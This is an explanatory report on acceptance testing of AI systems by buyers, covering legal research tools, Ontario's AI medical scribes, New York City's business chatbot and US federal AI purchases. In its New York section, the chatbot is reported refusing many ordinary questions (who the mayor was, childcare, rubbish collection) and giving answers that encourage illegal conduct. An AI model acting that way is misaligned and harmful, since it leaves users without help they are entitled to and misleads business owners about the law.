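The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides, checklists and articles. It did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) describes the criticism that followed. Thomson Reuters said the team had used the product for a purpose it was not intended for. A law firm's research chief put one of the failed questions to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer. The team replied that it had asked for access to that tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had refused.

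Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the team ran its questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. The tool gave more than twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones, mainly because it attempted more questions. When the two products gave a complete answer, they were wrong about equally often (44% and 46%). The critics were right that the first comparison was unfair, but the fairer one still did not support the claim about hallucinations.

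Thomson Reuters answered that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each result, and a more senior lawyer had settled any disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford team had asked types of questions its customers rarely or never ask.

The most unusual questions do not explain the gap. Excluding the questions with false premises and those about simple facts raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, Westlaw hallucinated nine times and Lexis+ AI never did. Thomson Reuters may still be right that its customers' questions are easier on the whole, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately made theirs difficult and did not present their figures as everyday error rates. In its reply, the company did not include its questions or define what counted as accurate, so nobody can tell how much of the gap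 comes from the questions and how much from the standard for accuracy.

Lawyers graded Thomson Reuters' test and people with legal expertise graded Stanford's, so the difference between 42% and about 90% is not evidence about lay graders. As with Epic's sepsis model, a buyer has to ask what the vendor counted as well as who counted it.

LexisNexis also objected. According to LawSites, it said that its own analysis showed far fewer hallucinations, that the study used a wider definition of hallucination, and that it had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April, after the tests. It nevertheless advertised the first version of the Stanford study, saying it found that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of its rival's product. That comparison was with Ask Practical Law AI. The rate for Lexis+ AI was about one and a half times that of the Westlaw tool.

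### Which errors a clerk could find

One of the study's examples shows how much a careful person without legal training might be able to check. Asked what standard courts use to judge abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*.

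| Check | Result | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | Yes | Following the link |
| Is the cited case still standing? | Yes, and LexisNexis's own checking service marked it as positive | Reading a symbol |
| Does the cited case describe the rule in the answer? | Yes | Reading the case |
| Is the rule still the law? | No | Knowing about the later decision |

A clerk could carry out the first three checks perfectly and still approve the incorrect answer. Many clerks would catch this mistake anyway, because *Dobbs* was front-page news, but few would have heard of a decision that changed the deadline for filing a claim in a bankruptcy.

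A clerk could have caught other errors. GPT-4 cited a statutory provision that did not exist, and the Westlaw tool described a paragraph that is not in the federal bankruptcy rules. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. A clerk who opened the case could have seen the other judge's name.

To catch some mistakes, the reader must understand what a court is doing. One Westlaw answer stated that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. A clerk who searched the decision for the word "unconstitutional" might find the argument and take it for the ruling. Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had no citation to look up.

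Thomson Reuters and the Stanford team disagree about how much harm citation errors do. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn, writing as head of Westlaw product management, considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer low-risk because a researcher will notice it on reading the source. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) argues that a real citation that doesn't support the answer may be worse than an invented one, since it makes the answer look trustworthy. Dahn's view is reasonable for a lawyer who reads every source before filing a brief, but less reassuring for a buyer whose staff only click on the links. Dahn also concedes that reviewing the cited sources does not always reveal that an answer is entirely wrong.

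In the city's test, the chatbot might say that a landlord has 60 days to return a deposit and link to the right section of the ordinance, which says 30. A clerk who reads the section will catch the error. If the section does say 60 but the council amended it last year, the clerk needs to know where amendments are published or ask the housing lawyer.

### The Vals reports

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published two comparisons of legal products with human lawyers in 2025. The first came out in February and, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), tested tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them. Law firms supplied questions and documents. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers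 beat the AI tools at editing contracts and at research in a database of company filings. LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research, which Vals AI postponed to the second report.

That report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* on legal research, appeared in October 2025. Law firms including Paul Hastings and Reed Smith wrote 200 questions, with reference answers and expected sources. Vals AI tested three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two other lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

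The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81%. Alexi, one of the vendors, reported in a press release that the lawyers scored 71% on accuracy.

These percentages are weighted scores, not shares of correct answers. Accuracy counted for 50%, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%, and graders could give partial credit for each. An answer that reached the right conclusion with a minor legal error, relied on second-best sources and read well would earn two of three points for accuracy, two of three for sources and full marks for presentation. Its total would be 70%, slightly more than the lawyers' average. Magesh and colleagues would have counted the same answer as hallucinated because it contained a false statement. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the difference between Westlaw's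 42% in 2024 and a product's 78% in 2025 as progress.

The reference answers also affected the comparison with lawyers. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. The AI products scored 80% to 100% with detailed accounts of the exceptions, while the lawyers scored 18% with a brief answer that a client paying by the hour might have preferred. Vals AI thinks lawyers generally lost marks for being succinct, since a short answer may omit something on the reference list. The lawyers did better on a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker. They scored 100% because they understood that it concerned securities, whereas some AI products answered as if it were about real estate.

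Some faults got through even with experts on both sides of the test. Two questions named the wrong jurisdiction, and Vals AI noticed only after collecting the answers. On another question, graders gave ChatGPT half a point on average for a response that did not attempt an answer, and Vals AI says it does not know why. A third evaluator verified scores of zero, but the published method does not include the same check for full marks.

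Vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. A buyer considering Westlaw or Lexis+ AI would therefore have learned nothing about either from the Vals report. If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores make the market look better than it is, even if each score is accurate. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

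Buyers with enough lawyers can run their own tests, but it takes time. The law firm Allens (2025) had 23 senior lawyers mark general-purpose models' answers to questions on Australian law, and several new models came out before the firm finished. Paul Weiss, one of the richest US firms, spent nearly a year and a half testing a legal AI product. According to Stanford HAI, the firm did not develop "hard metrics" because checking the output took so much work that efficiency gains were difficult to measure.

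### Legal AI in late 2026

The error rates from 2024 are dated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the Stanford study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions of the products. None of the later evaluations described here repeats the study's questions on the current versions. The vendors' language has also changed. In *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis*, Thomson Reuters markets CoCounsel Legal as "Fiduciary‑Grade AI", which is even harder to test than "hallucination-free".

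*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) is the newest account. Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a public database of court records, published it in November. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions courts had set aside. The cases were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing.

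Hicks matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. A free lookup tool can show that a cited case doesn't exist. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, can flag a case that has been overturned. Somebody has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point. Recognizing a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case. The first two checks are cheap enough for a buyer to run on every citation in an acceptance test, which would leave the lawyer more time for the other two.

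Even when a qualified person is available, AI output may go unchecked. Courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database that Hicks cites, and more than 800 of those decisions involve licensed lawyers. Most of those lawyers could presumably have looked up a case and found that it did not exist.

### The missing comparison

None of the legal evaluations described here had both lawyers and a buying organisation's non-lawyer staff grade the same answers. They therefore show how often legal tools were wrong, but not how many of those errors the staff would have accepted as correct.

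Researchers could measure this without paying for much new expert work. Magesh and colleagues published a random half of their questions, with the tools' answers and the expert grades, and held back the rest for future tests. The published half should contain about 110 hallucinated answers across the four products. City clerks could grade these, mixed with the accurate ones, without seeing the experts' grades. If the clerks passed half of the 110, the 95% interval for their miss rate would run from roughly 41% to 59%, much narrower than the city could get from 60 re-graded passes. The researchers could also let one group of clerks use a citation lookup and a citator, to see how much these help. But the answers date from 2024, and if the errors in newer products are harder to notice, clerks would miss more of them than this experiment suggested.

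## Audits of AI systems bought by public bodies

Auditors of public bodies can demand the scoring sheets, graders' comments and internal reports from an acceptance test, which a private buyer can keep to itself. Auditors in Ontario and New York City recently examined such records and showed where the checking of an AI system went wrong. In Ontario, qualified graders found serious errors, but the purchasing agency approved the systems anyway. In New York, the agency responsible for a chatbot graded it and reported a score that its own figures only partly supported.

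### What Ontario's graders found

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers several systems, including AI scribes for doctors. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors through a competition. It consulted the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health (a provincial agency) and OntarioMD (which helps doctors use digital tools). Since April 2025, doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists have been able to buy scribes from the approved list, but they may also buy others.

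The competition had two stages. In the first, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, Supply Ontario scored each bid out of 530 points, 20 of them for the accuracy of the notes.

To assess accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors ran the recordings through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete. In one respect this was a better test than the trial at Davis, where physicians graded notes from memory, because these notes could be checked against a recording.

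The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors:

- Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine made something up. Some added a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious, although nobody in the recordings had discussed these things.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

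The figure for the last item depends heavily on how vendors are counted. The Auditor General's chart of error types lists six vendors (30%) under incomplete information, but 85% of vendors left out such details at least once.

These figures count vendors, so they do not give an error rate per note. Two recordings are also very few. If a scribe gets a drug wrong in one note out of ten, two recordings give only a 19% chance of catching an error, and a buyer would need 29 for a 95% chance. Twelve of the 20 scribes got a drug wrong, which suggests either that such errors were very common or that one recording contained a drug name that was hard to make out.

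The auditors reviewed comments that the evaluators had written during the competition; they did not run the tests themselves. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which the Auditor General spoke, attributes the findings to "subsequent testing" by staff from Ontario Health and the Ministry of Health, but it has the timing and one of the organisations wrong. The timing matters because errors discovered only after approval would suggest a weak test, and the evaluators had noted these errors before Supply Ontario approved any vendor.

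### How inaccurate scribes passed

A vendor needed 371 of the 530 points, or 70%. The table shows what the points were for and how many the approved vendors earned on average.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 | 68% |
| System security | 93 | 55 | 59% |
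| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Note templates, languages and similar features | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Supply Ontario set no minimum score for any single criterion in this stage. The average approved vendor earned 393 points excluding accuracy, so it would have passed by 22 points even with a zero for accuracy. Agreeing to sign the contract without changes was worth more than two and a half times as many points as writing an accurate note.

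Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, far more than accuracy and exactly the difference between the maximum score and the pass mark. A vendor with no points for local presence needed full marks for everything else, including accuracy, while one with no points for accuracy could lose another 139 points elsewhere and still pass. The Auditor General points out that a bidder could have passed with zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls combined if it scored 371 of the remaining 407 points.

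Experts graded the notes and the vendors still passed, so these were not, strictly speaking, wrong acceptances. Stricter grading could have lowered a vendor's total by at most the 20 points available. The approved vendors passed by an average of 34 points, so most would probably have passed whatever grades the evaluators gave.

The published figures cover only the approved vendors. They don't show whether any vendor whose system wrote better notes was rejected because, for example, its headquarters were in another province.

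### Weights, minimums and live demonstrations

The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias in future AI purchases, and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weighting, arguing that the combined weight of the mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. The mandatory criteria appear to be those of the first stage, where vendors only had to declare compliance, so they added no independent check of the notes. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores for future AI systems, although its reply covered security and privacy controls but not accuracy.

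A minimum score for accuracy would have made more difference than a moderate increase in its weight. If Supply Ontario had doubled the points for accuracy to 40 and kept the pass mark at 70%, vendors would have needed 385 of 550 points. The average approved vendor scored 393 on the other criteria, so it could still have passed with zero for accuracy. If accuracy had been worth 60 points, the same vendor would have needed only 6 of them.

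If vendors had needed 70% for accuracy, as they did for the total score, at least three of the 20 would have failed, because 18 scores of 14 or more out of 20 would have put the average above the actual 12. The number could be much higher, but the Auditor General published only the average. A rule that failed any scribe for recording the wrong drug would have removed 12 vendors. That might be too harsh if all 12 got the same badly recorded word wrong, which is another reason to use more than two recordings.

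The procedure was also weak because the vendors produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result without making that statement false. If a scribe writes an error-free note half the time, the chance of getting two clean notes is 25% with one attempt at each recording and 88% with four. All 20 vendors submitted notes with errors, so there is little sign that they selected notes effectively, but the evaluators could not tell whether the notes were typical or the best of several attempts.

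The Auditor General recommended mandatory live demonstrations. Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to "consider" using them. It also agreed to look into making doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. OntarioMD had told doctors to check their notes, but the approved AI scribes did not have to include a sign-off step.

### Have the scribes improved since?

Critics of the audit argue that its findings are out of date. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said that the evaluation was several years old and that newer systems were better. According to the magazine, the tests took place before a set of approvals in 2024. The Auditor General doesn't date the tests but says the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025. Participants at the C.D. Howe meeting made a similar but more cautious point, that the findings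 apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

The scribes have probably improved, as language models in general have. But nobody has published a repeat of Ontario's test on the current versions, and Falk himself thought that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate. Better scribes also would not fix the scoring rule. If Supply Ontario scored new products the same way, any that had not improved would still pass.

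Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for public procurement, defended the purchase differently. He stressed that the errors had occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The errors in the test notes did occur during the review, but an acceptance test is meant to find errors before doctors start using a product, and Supply Ontario went on to approve all 20 of these vendors.

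Falk's stronger argument is that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. A doctor who remembers prescribing one drug has a good chance of noticing if the note names another. Omissions are harder to spot, and 17 of the scribes left things out.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two Ontario doctors who use AI scribes, argue that Supply Ontario's main failing was relying too heavily on what vendors reported about themselves (*If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, Healthy Debate). They are right about security. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and Supply Ontario took their word that they stored data in Canada. But the province did get an independent opinion on accuracy, which it gave 4% of the marks.

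Raza and Spithoff also note that physicians were assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. A family doctor choosing from the list would see the approval but not the evaluators' comments. Publishing each vendor's accuracy score would have cost the province almost nothing and would have let doctors set their own minimum score.

A later national programme did use live demonstrations. Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded organisation, offered free AI scribe licences to up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and an outside advisory group helped test the vendors. In an independent evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated the scribes as valuable to their practice and about 80% reported significantly less mental effort. These are good reasons to buy a scribe, but they don't show whether its notes are complete, because a clinician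 who has overlooked a missing detail will also report that the tool saved effort.

### A vendor's test that nobody challenged

The same Ontario audit describes how the province relied on the vendor's own tests when it bought a service that confirms people's identity online by comparing faces. The vendor's 2022 test report covered 214 people and stated that the group was "too small". A 2023 report on attempts to fool the system covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report and had no plan for more representative tests when the audit ended in November 2025.

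A sample of 214 people can hide serious problems for smaller groups. If a group made up 5% of the sample, the test would have included about 11 of its members. Even if the system had recognised all 11, its true failure rate for that group could have been as high as 24% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The vendor had put the warning in writing, so the ministry could see the problem without an expert in face recognition. The ministry has since reported that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it on diverse users and letting people verify their identity in person.

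### New York City's 95%

The second audit concerns a system much like the imaginary housing chatbot. In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on the city's web pages. In March 2025, the city added material from 311, its general information service. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to bring city services together online. By October 2025, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had spent more than $100 million on MyCity, much of it on outside contractors.

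The New York City Comptroller's audit report on MyCity (2025) briefly examines how the agency checked the chatbot. For the launch year, the agency could produce only a one-page summary of a test, and the auditors could not tell from it whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. By 2025 the agency was reviewing the chatbot's answers every week. It told the auditors that accuracy was consistently above 95%, that there were almost no hallucinations, and that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses.

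The auditors recalculated the first figure. The agency had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts "recorded", which was smaller than the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by the number of questions asked gave accuracy rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.

Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them, and reviewers judge 860 answers accurate. The accuracy is 96% of the recorded questions but 86% of all questions. Either figure could be wrong, because the first excludes the 100 unrecorded questions and the second counts them all as failures, although the chatbot may have answered some of them well. Counting them as failures would be fair if the chatbot had crashed or refused to answer, but the audit does not explain why some questions went unrecorded.

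The agency's rate also excluded answers that its reviewers had labelled "Room for Improvement", and the recalculated rates apparently exclude them too. The auditors do not report how many answers received this label. It could cover anything from a clumsy sentence to a missing legal requirement, so a buyer should ask to see these answers before accepting any percentage that excludes them.

Changing the denominator cannot correct the reviewers' mistakes. If they approved an answer that misstated the law, it counts as accurate in both calculations. Suppose the reviewers passed every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Recalculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 70% to 85%. Neither the audit nor the agency's reply identifies the reviewers or says whether any of them knew business law, so there is no basis for estimating what share of the wrong answers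 they missed.

The claim of almost no hallucinations is also puzzling. The agency defined a hallucination as a response that was false or fabricated, or used content from outside its approved sources. If up to 5% of the answers were inaccurate but almost none were false, most of the inaccurate ones must have had some other fault, such as refusing a question the chatbot should have answered. Or the reviewers may not have checked closely for false statements.

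The chatbot refused many questions. One of the agency's weekly reports analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had not answered 23 of them, including questions about who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. It also refused some questions about rubbish collection and business licences, replying that its knowledge was limited to city government topics.

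### Fifty complaints and two percentages

The agency and the auditors drew opposite conclusions from the same user feedback. People asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty of them gave a thumbs-down, so the auditors reported that 71% of the users who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The agency's figure was around 2.25%, which is roughly the 50 thumbs-down ratings divided by the 2,200 questions.

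The auditors objected that the agency assumed everyone who clicked neither button was satisfied. They are right, but their own figure covers only about 3% of the questions, and annoyed users may be more likely to click. Neither percentage measures accuracy. Users can see when the chatbot has refused to answer, but a shop owner who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Such feedback will therefore tend to reveal unhelpful answers more often than convincing errors.

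### What the auditors tested

The auditors also put questions to the chatbot themselves. When they asked whether a restaurant could dispose of its rubbish five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words, and it gave a detailed answer. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while "5 year old kid" produced a detailed reply. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors worried that this would put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

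These are simple versions of the metamorphic tests that Terragni recommends. They were enough to cast doubt on the agency's reviews, since its August 2025 report had recorded no inconsistent responses. But such tests detect only inconsistency, and the audit does not report whether the detailed answer about rubbish was correct.

The auditors say they tested the chatbot's accuracy, including on questions that the press had already shown it getting wrong. But their published findings concern consistency, refusals and arithmetic. They do not report how many answers misstated the law, so the audit cannot show whether the legal errors from 2024 persisted.

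The agency rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot more systematically for flaws. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the agency said the chatbot was 95% to 99% accurate and accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". It also argued that generative AI will sometimes answer the same question differently.

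The complaint about isolated examples is partly justified. The auditors did not report how many questions they repeated or how often the answers changed, and they acknowledge that their test results cannot be generalized to all the chatbot's answers. But the agency had the full record of questions and answers and could have supplied the missing context by publishing a sample with its reviewers' grades.

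### Errors of law

Reporters had already checked some of the law. The technology news outlet The Markup published an investigation with the local newsroom THE CITY on 29 March 2024 and followed it up with *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior*. Entrepreneur magazine made a separate check that year. The table combines errors from The Markup and Entrepreneur.

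| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May a business take some of its workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| May a store refuse cash? | Yes | No, since November 2020 |
| May a landlord reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour |
| Must a business post the full price, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout? | No | Yes, under a law that took effect in February |

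These are selected examples, so they do not give an error rate, but they show that careful testers without a law degree could have found serious errors. The city's consumer protection rules require stores to accept cash, and the minimum wage is easy to look up. The surcharge rule was harder to check because it had only just changed, so a clerk who relied on an old leaflet would have agreed with the chatbot.

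Judging the answers to other questions probably does require a lawyer. A tenant attorney asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. When The Markup's reporters asked the same question twice, both replies were very different from the attorney's. The reporters could see that the answers conflicted, but that wasn't enough to determine which was closest to the law.

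City officials had been confident in the chatbot. Kevin Kim, who headed the department for small businesses, told a panel in March 2024 that it had "garnered trust". Shekar and colleagues' experiment with medical answers suggests that users' trust is poor evidence of accuracy.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city kept the chatbot online after its errors became public. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

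According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city later improved some answers but also seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer. If refusals do not count against accuracy, such limits can raise the reported score without improving any answers. The limits may have contributed to the refusals the auditors found in 2025.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in early 2026 and said that ending it could save around half a million dollars. A spokesperson said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and THE CITY and told him about it. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

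New York had been testing the chatbot for more than two years, and agency officials had told the auditors that they had no plans to end the test. The public used the chatbot throughout, but New York never had to decide whether it was good enough to accept. A threshold set in advance, with a date for applying it, would have forced that decision.

### Better graders or better rules

TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that oversees the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that the IRS had expanded its chat tools for people who owe tax, including a chatbot, without analysing them or setting any performance measures. IRS statistics showed one employee handling as many as 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three.

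TIGTA asked the IRS to fix broken links and inadequate responses in the automated part of the service. This part matches keywords against a stored list, so it is only loosely comparable to the New York chatbot. A person who knows no tax law can find a broken link or reject the figure of 603 chats, but judging whether an answer about tax debts is correct is harder. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that the inspector general told the IRS to develop a way to measure accuracy.

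Ontario and New York would have needed different remedies. Ontario already had competent graders and a record of the scribes' errors. It needed a rule under which a wrong drug or an invented blood test could stop an approval. Without that rule, graders with more medical expertise would have documented the errors in more detail, but the scribes would still have passed.

New York needed to measure how well its reviewers graded the chatbot's answers. The chatbot received about 250 questions a week in the summer of 2025. A lawyer who knew the city's business rules, spending five minutes on each answer, could have graded a full week's answers in about 21 hours without seeing the reviewers' grades. Comparing the lawyer's grades with the reviewers' would have given the chatbot's accuracy for that week and an estimate of the reviewers' miss rate. The audit includes neither figure, and neither can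 be derived from the agency's 95% figure.

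## How public buyers say they test

The auditors in Ontario and New York City could read the buyers' internal records. For most other public purchases, the evidence is what officials have told interviewers or written about their own projects. These officials usually describe the procedure but don't give a score or say who judged the answers.

### Thirteen purchases by US federal agencies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. The purchases range from facial comparison at airports to a chatbot for building maintenance. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials behind the purchases,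 as well as senior buyers at the four agencies and the Department of Commerce.

GAO kept the difficulties that most of the five agencies had mentioned, sorted the commonest into six groups, and then checked that all five had experienced them:

- access to subject matter experts
- protection of government data and intellectual property rights
- purchasing procedures that are too slow for AI
- defining requirements and contract terms
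- early testing and continuous evaluation
- pricing and overall cost

The agencies' unanimity is less striking than it looks because GAO went back to confirm each item. The list also doesn't rank the problems by how much harm they do.

By a shortage of subject matter experts, the officials mainly meant too few data scientists and software engineers, rather than too few people who can judge a system's answers. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because it had too little technical expertise. A data scientist could help write those criteria, but judging whether the system had understood a veteran's claim would take someone who handles such claims, and the department already employs many of them. The distinction mostly disappears at the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security. It was buying software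 that detects unusual network activity, so the cybersecurity experts it lacked were also the domain experts.

### What the agencies tested

Officials at the federal standards institute, NIST, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the services vary so much. Some agencies have built their own tests. GSA runs leading models through a set of performance tests for USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to several chatbots. It repeats the tests to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The team behind Maven, a military system that picks out potential targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. Its early contracts had lacked clear requirements, so it could not hold vendors to account.

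Other purchases left less room for testing. FEMA, the disaster relief agency, bought a tool to help draft plans for reducing damage from future disasters. It used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and it then could not make the vendor test the tool after the award. GSA acquired its maintenance chatbot as an extra with other software. Nobody had defined what the agency needed a chatbot to do, so there was no requirement to test it against.

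Another FEMA team did notice that its system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. The team also expected errors in regions unlike those in the training images. It told the vendor but did not write any of this down, so a different office using the same contract would not have known about it. In Ontario, the graders' findings were on file, but the scoring rule gave them little weight. FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026, Homeland Security reported that FEMA had retired both this system and the planning tool.

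Veterans Affairs rejected at least one system after evaluating it. The system searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and the department retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Comparing a new system with the current one is a sensible test, since a buyer may find it easier to agree on "better than what we have" than on a percentage. The comparison still requires someone to decide which responses show a risk of suicide, and GAO does not report who did that or how.

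GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and warns that they do not represent federal purchasing as a whole. It relied on officials' accounts and contract documents and did not grade any system's output. The review is good evidence that agencies find testing difficult, but it contains no miss rate for any grader, and readers can't use it to estimate how often agencies accept systems they should reject.

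### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Department of Defense applies its principles for "Responsible AI", which are meant to make its systems safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, each about a single AI project. These ten projects were fewer than 3% of the 378 the department had reported by February 2026.

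The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, notes that some projects were at an early stage, which may excuse the three who did not know about monitoring. The four who had found no risks are harder to interpret, because a team could give that answer whether it had looked carefully or barely looked.

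Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) mentions an Air Force complaint that vendors' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. As with the AI scribes, a buyer can still test such a model, for example on 500 images whose contents its own analysts already know.

The department is also short of people to advise on such tests. Its Responsible AI Division, whose work includes assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. As with the civilian agencies, the shortage is of AI experts. We can't tell from this whether the Army has enough people who can recognise a vehicle in a photograph, or whether anyone asks them to grade the system's output.

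### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts had the domain experts that many buyers lack. The court system worked with LawDroid, a legal technology company, to develop the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), using a grant from the National Center for State Courts. AVA answers the public's questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. According to *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025), the court's team began with the court administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys. The attorneys were needed to review content, test the chatbot and give feedback. Runyon adds that an initial project of this kind often takes about 30% of each team member's time.

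Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, describes the procedure in the notes to an episode with the project's leaders. The team wrote 91 questions that court users might ask, asked AVA each one, recorded the answers, and judged their accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then refined AVA's responses. After several rounds, the team reduced the list to 15 questions for continued evaluation and quality control.

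Those counts are slightly off. The short list, posted as Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026), has 16 questions. The long version that Court Leader posted has 89, and at least two of them appear twice.

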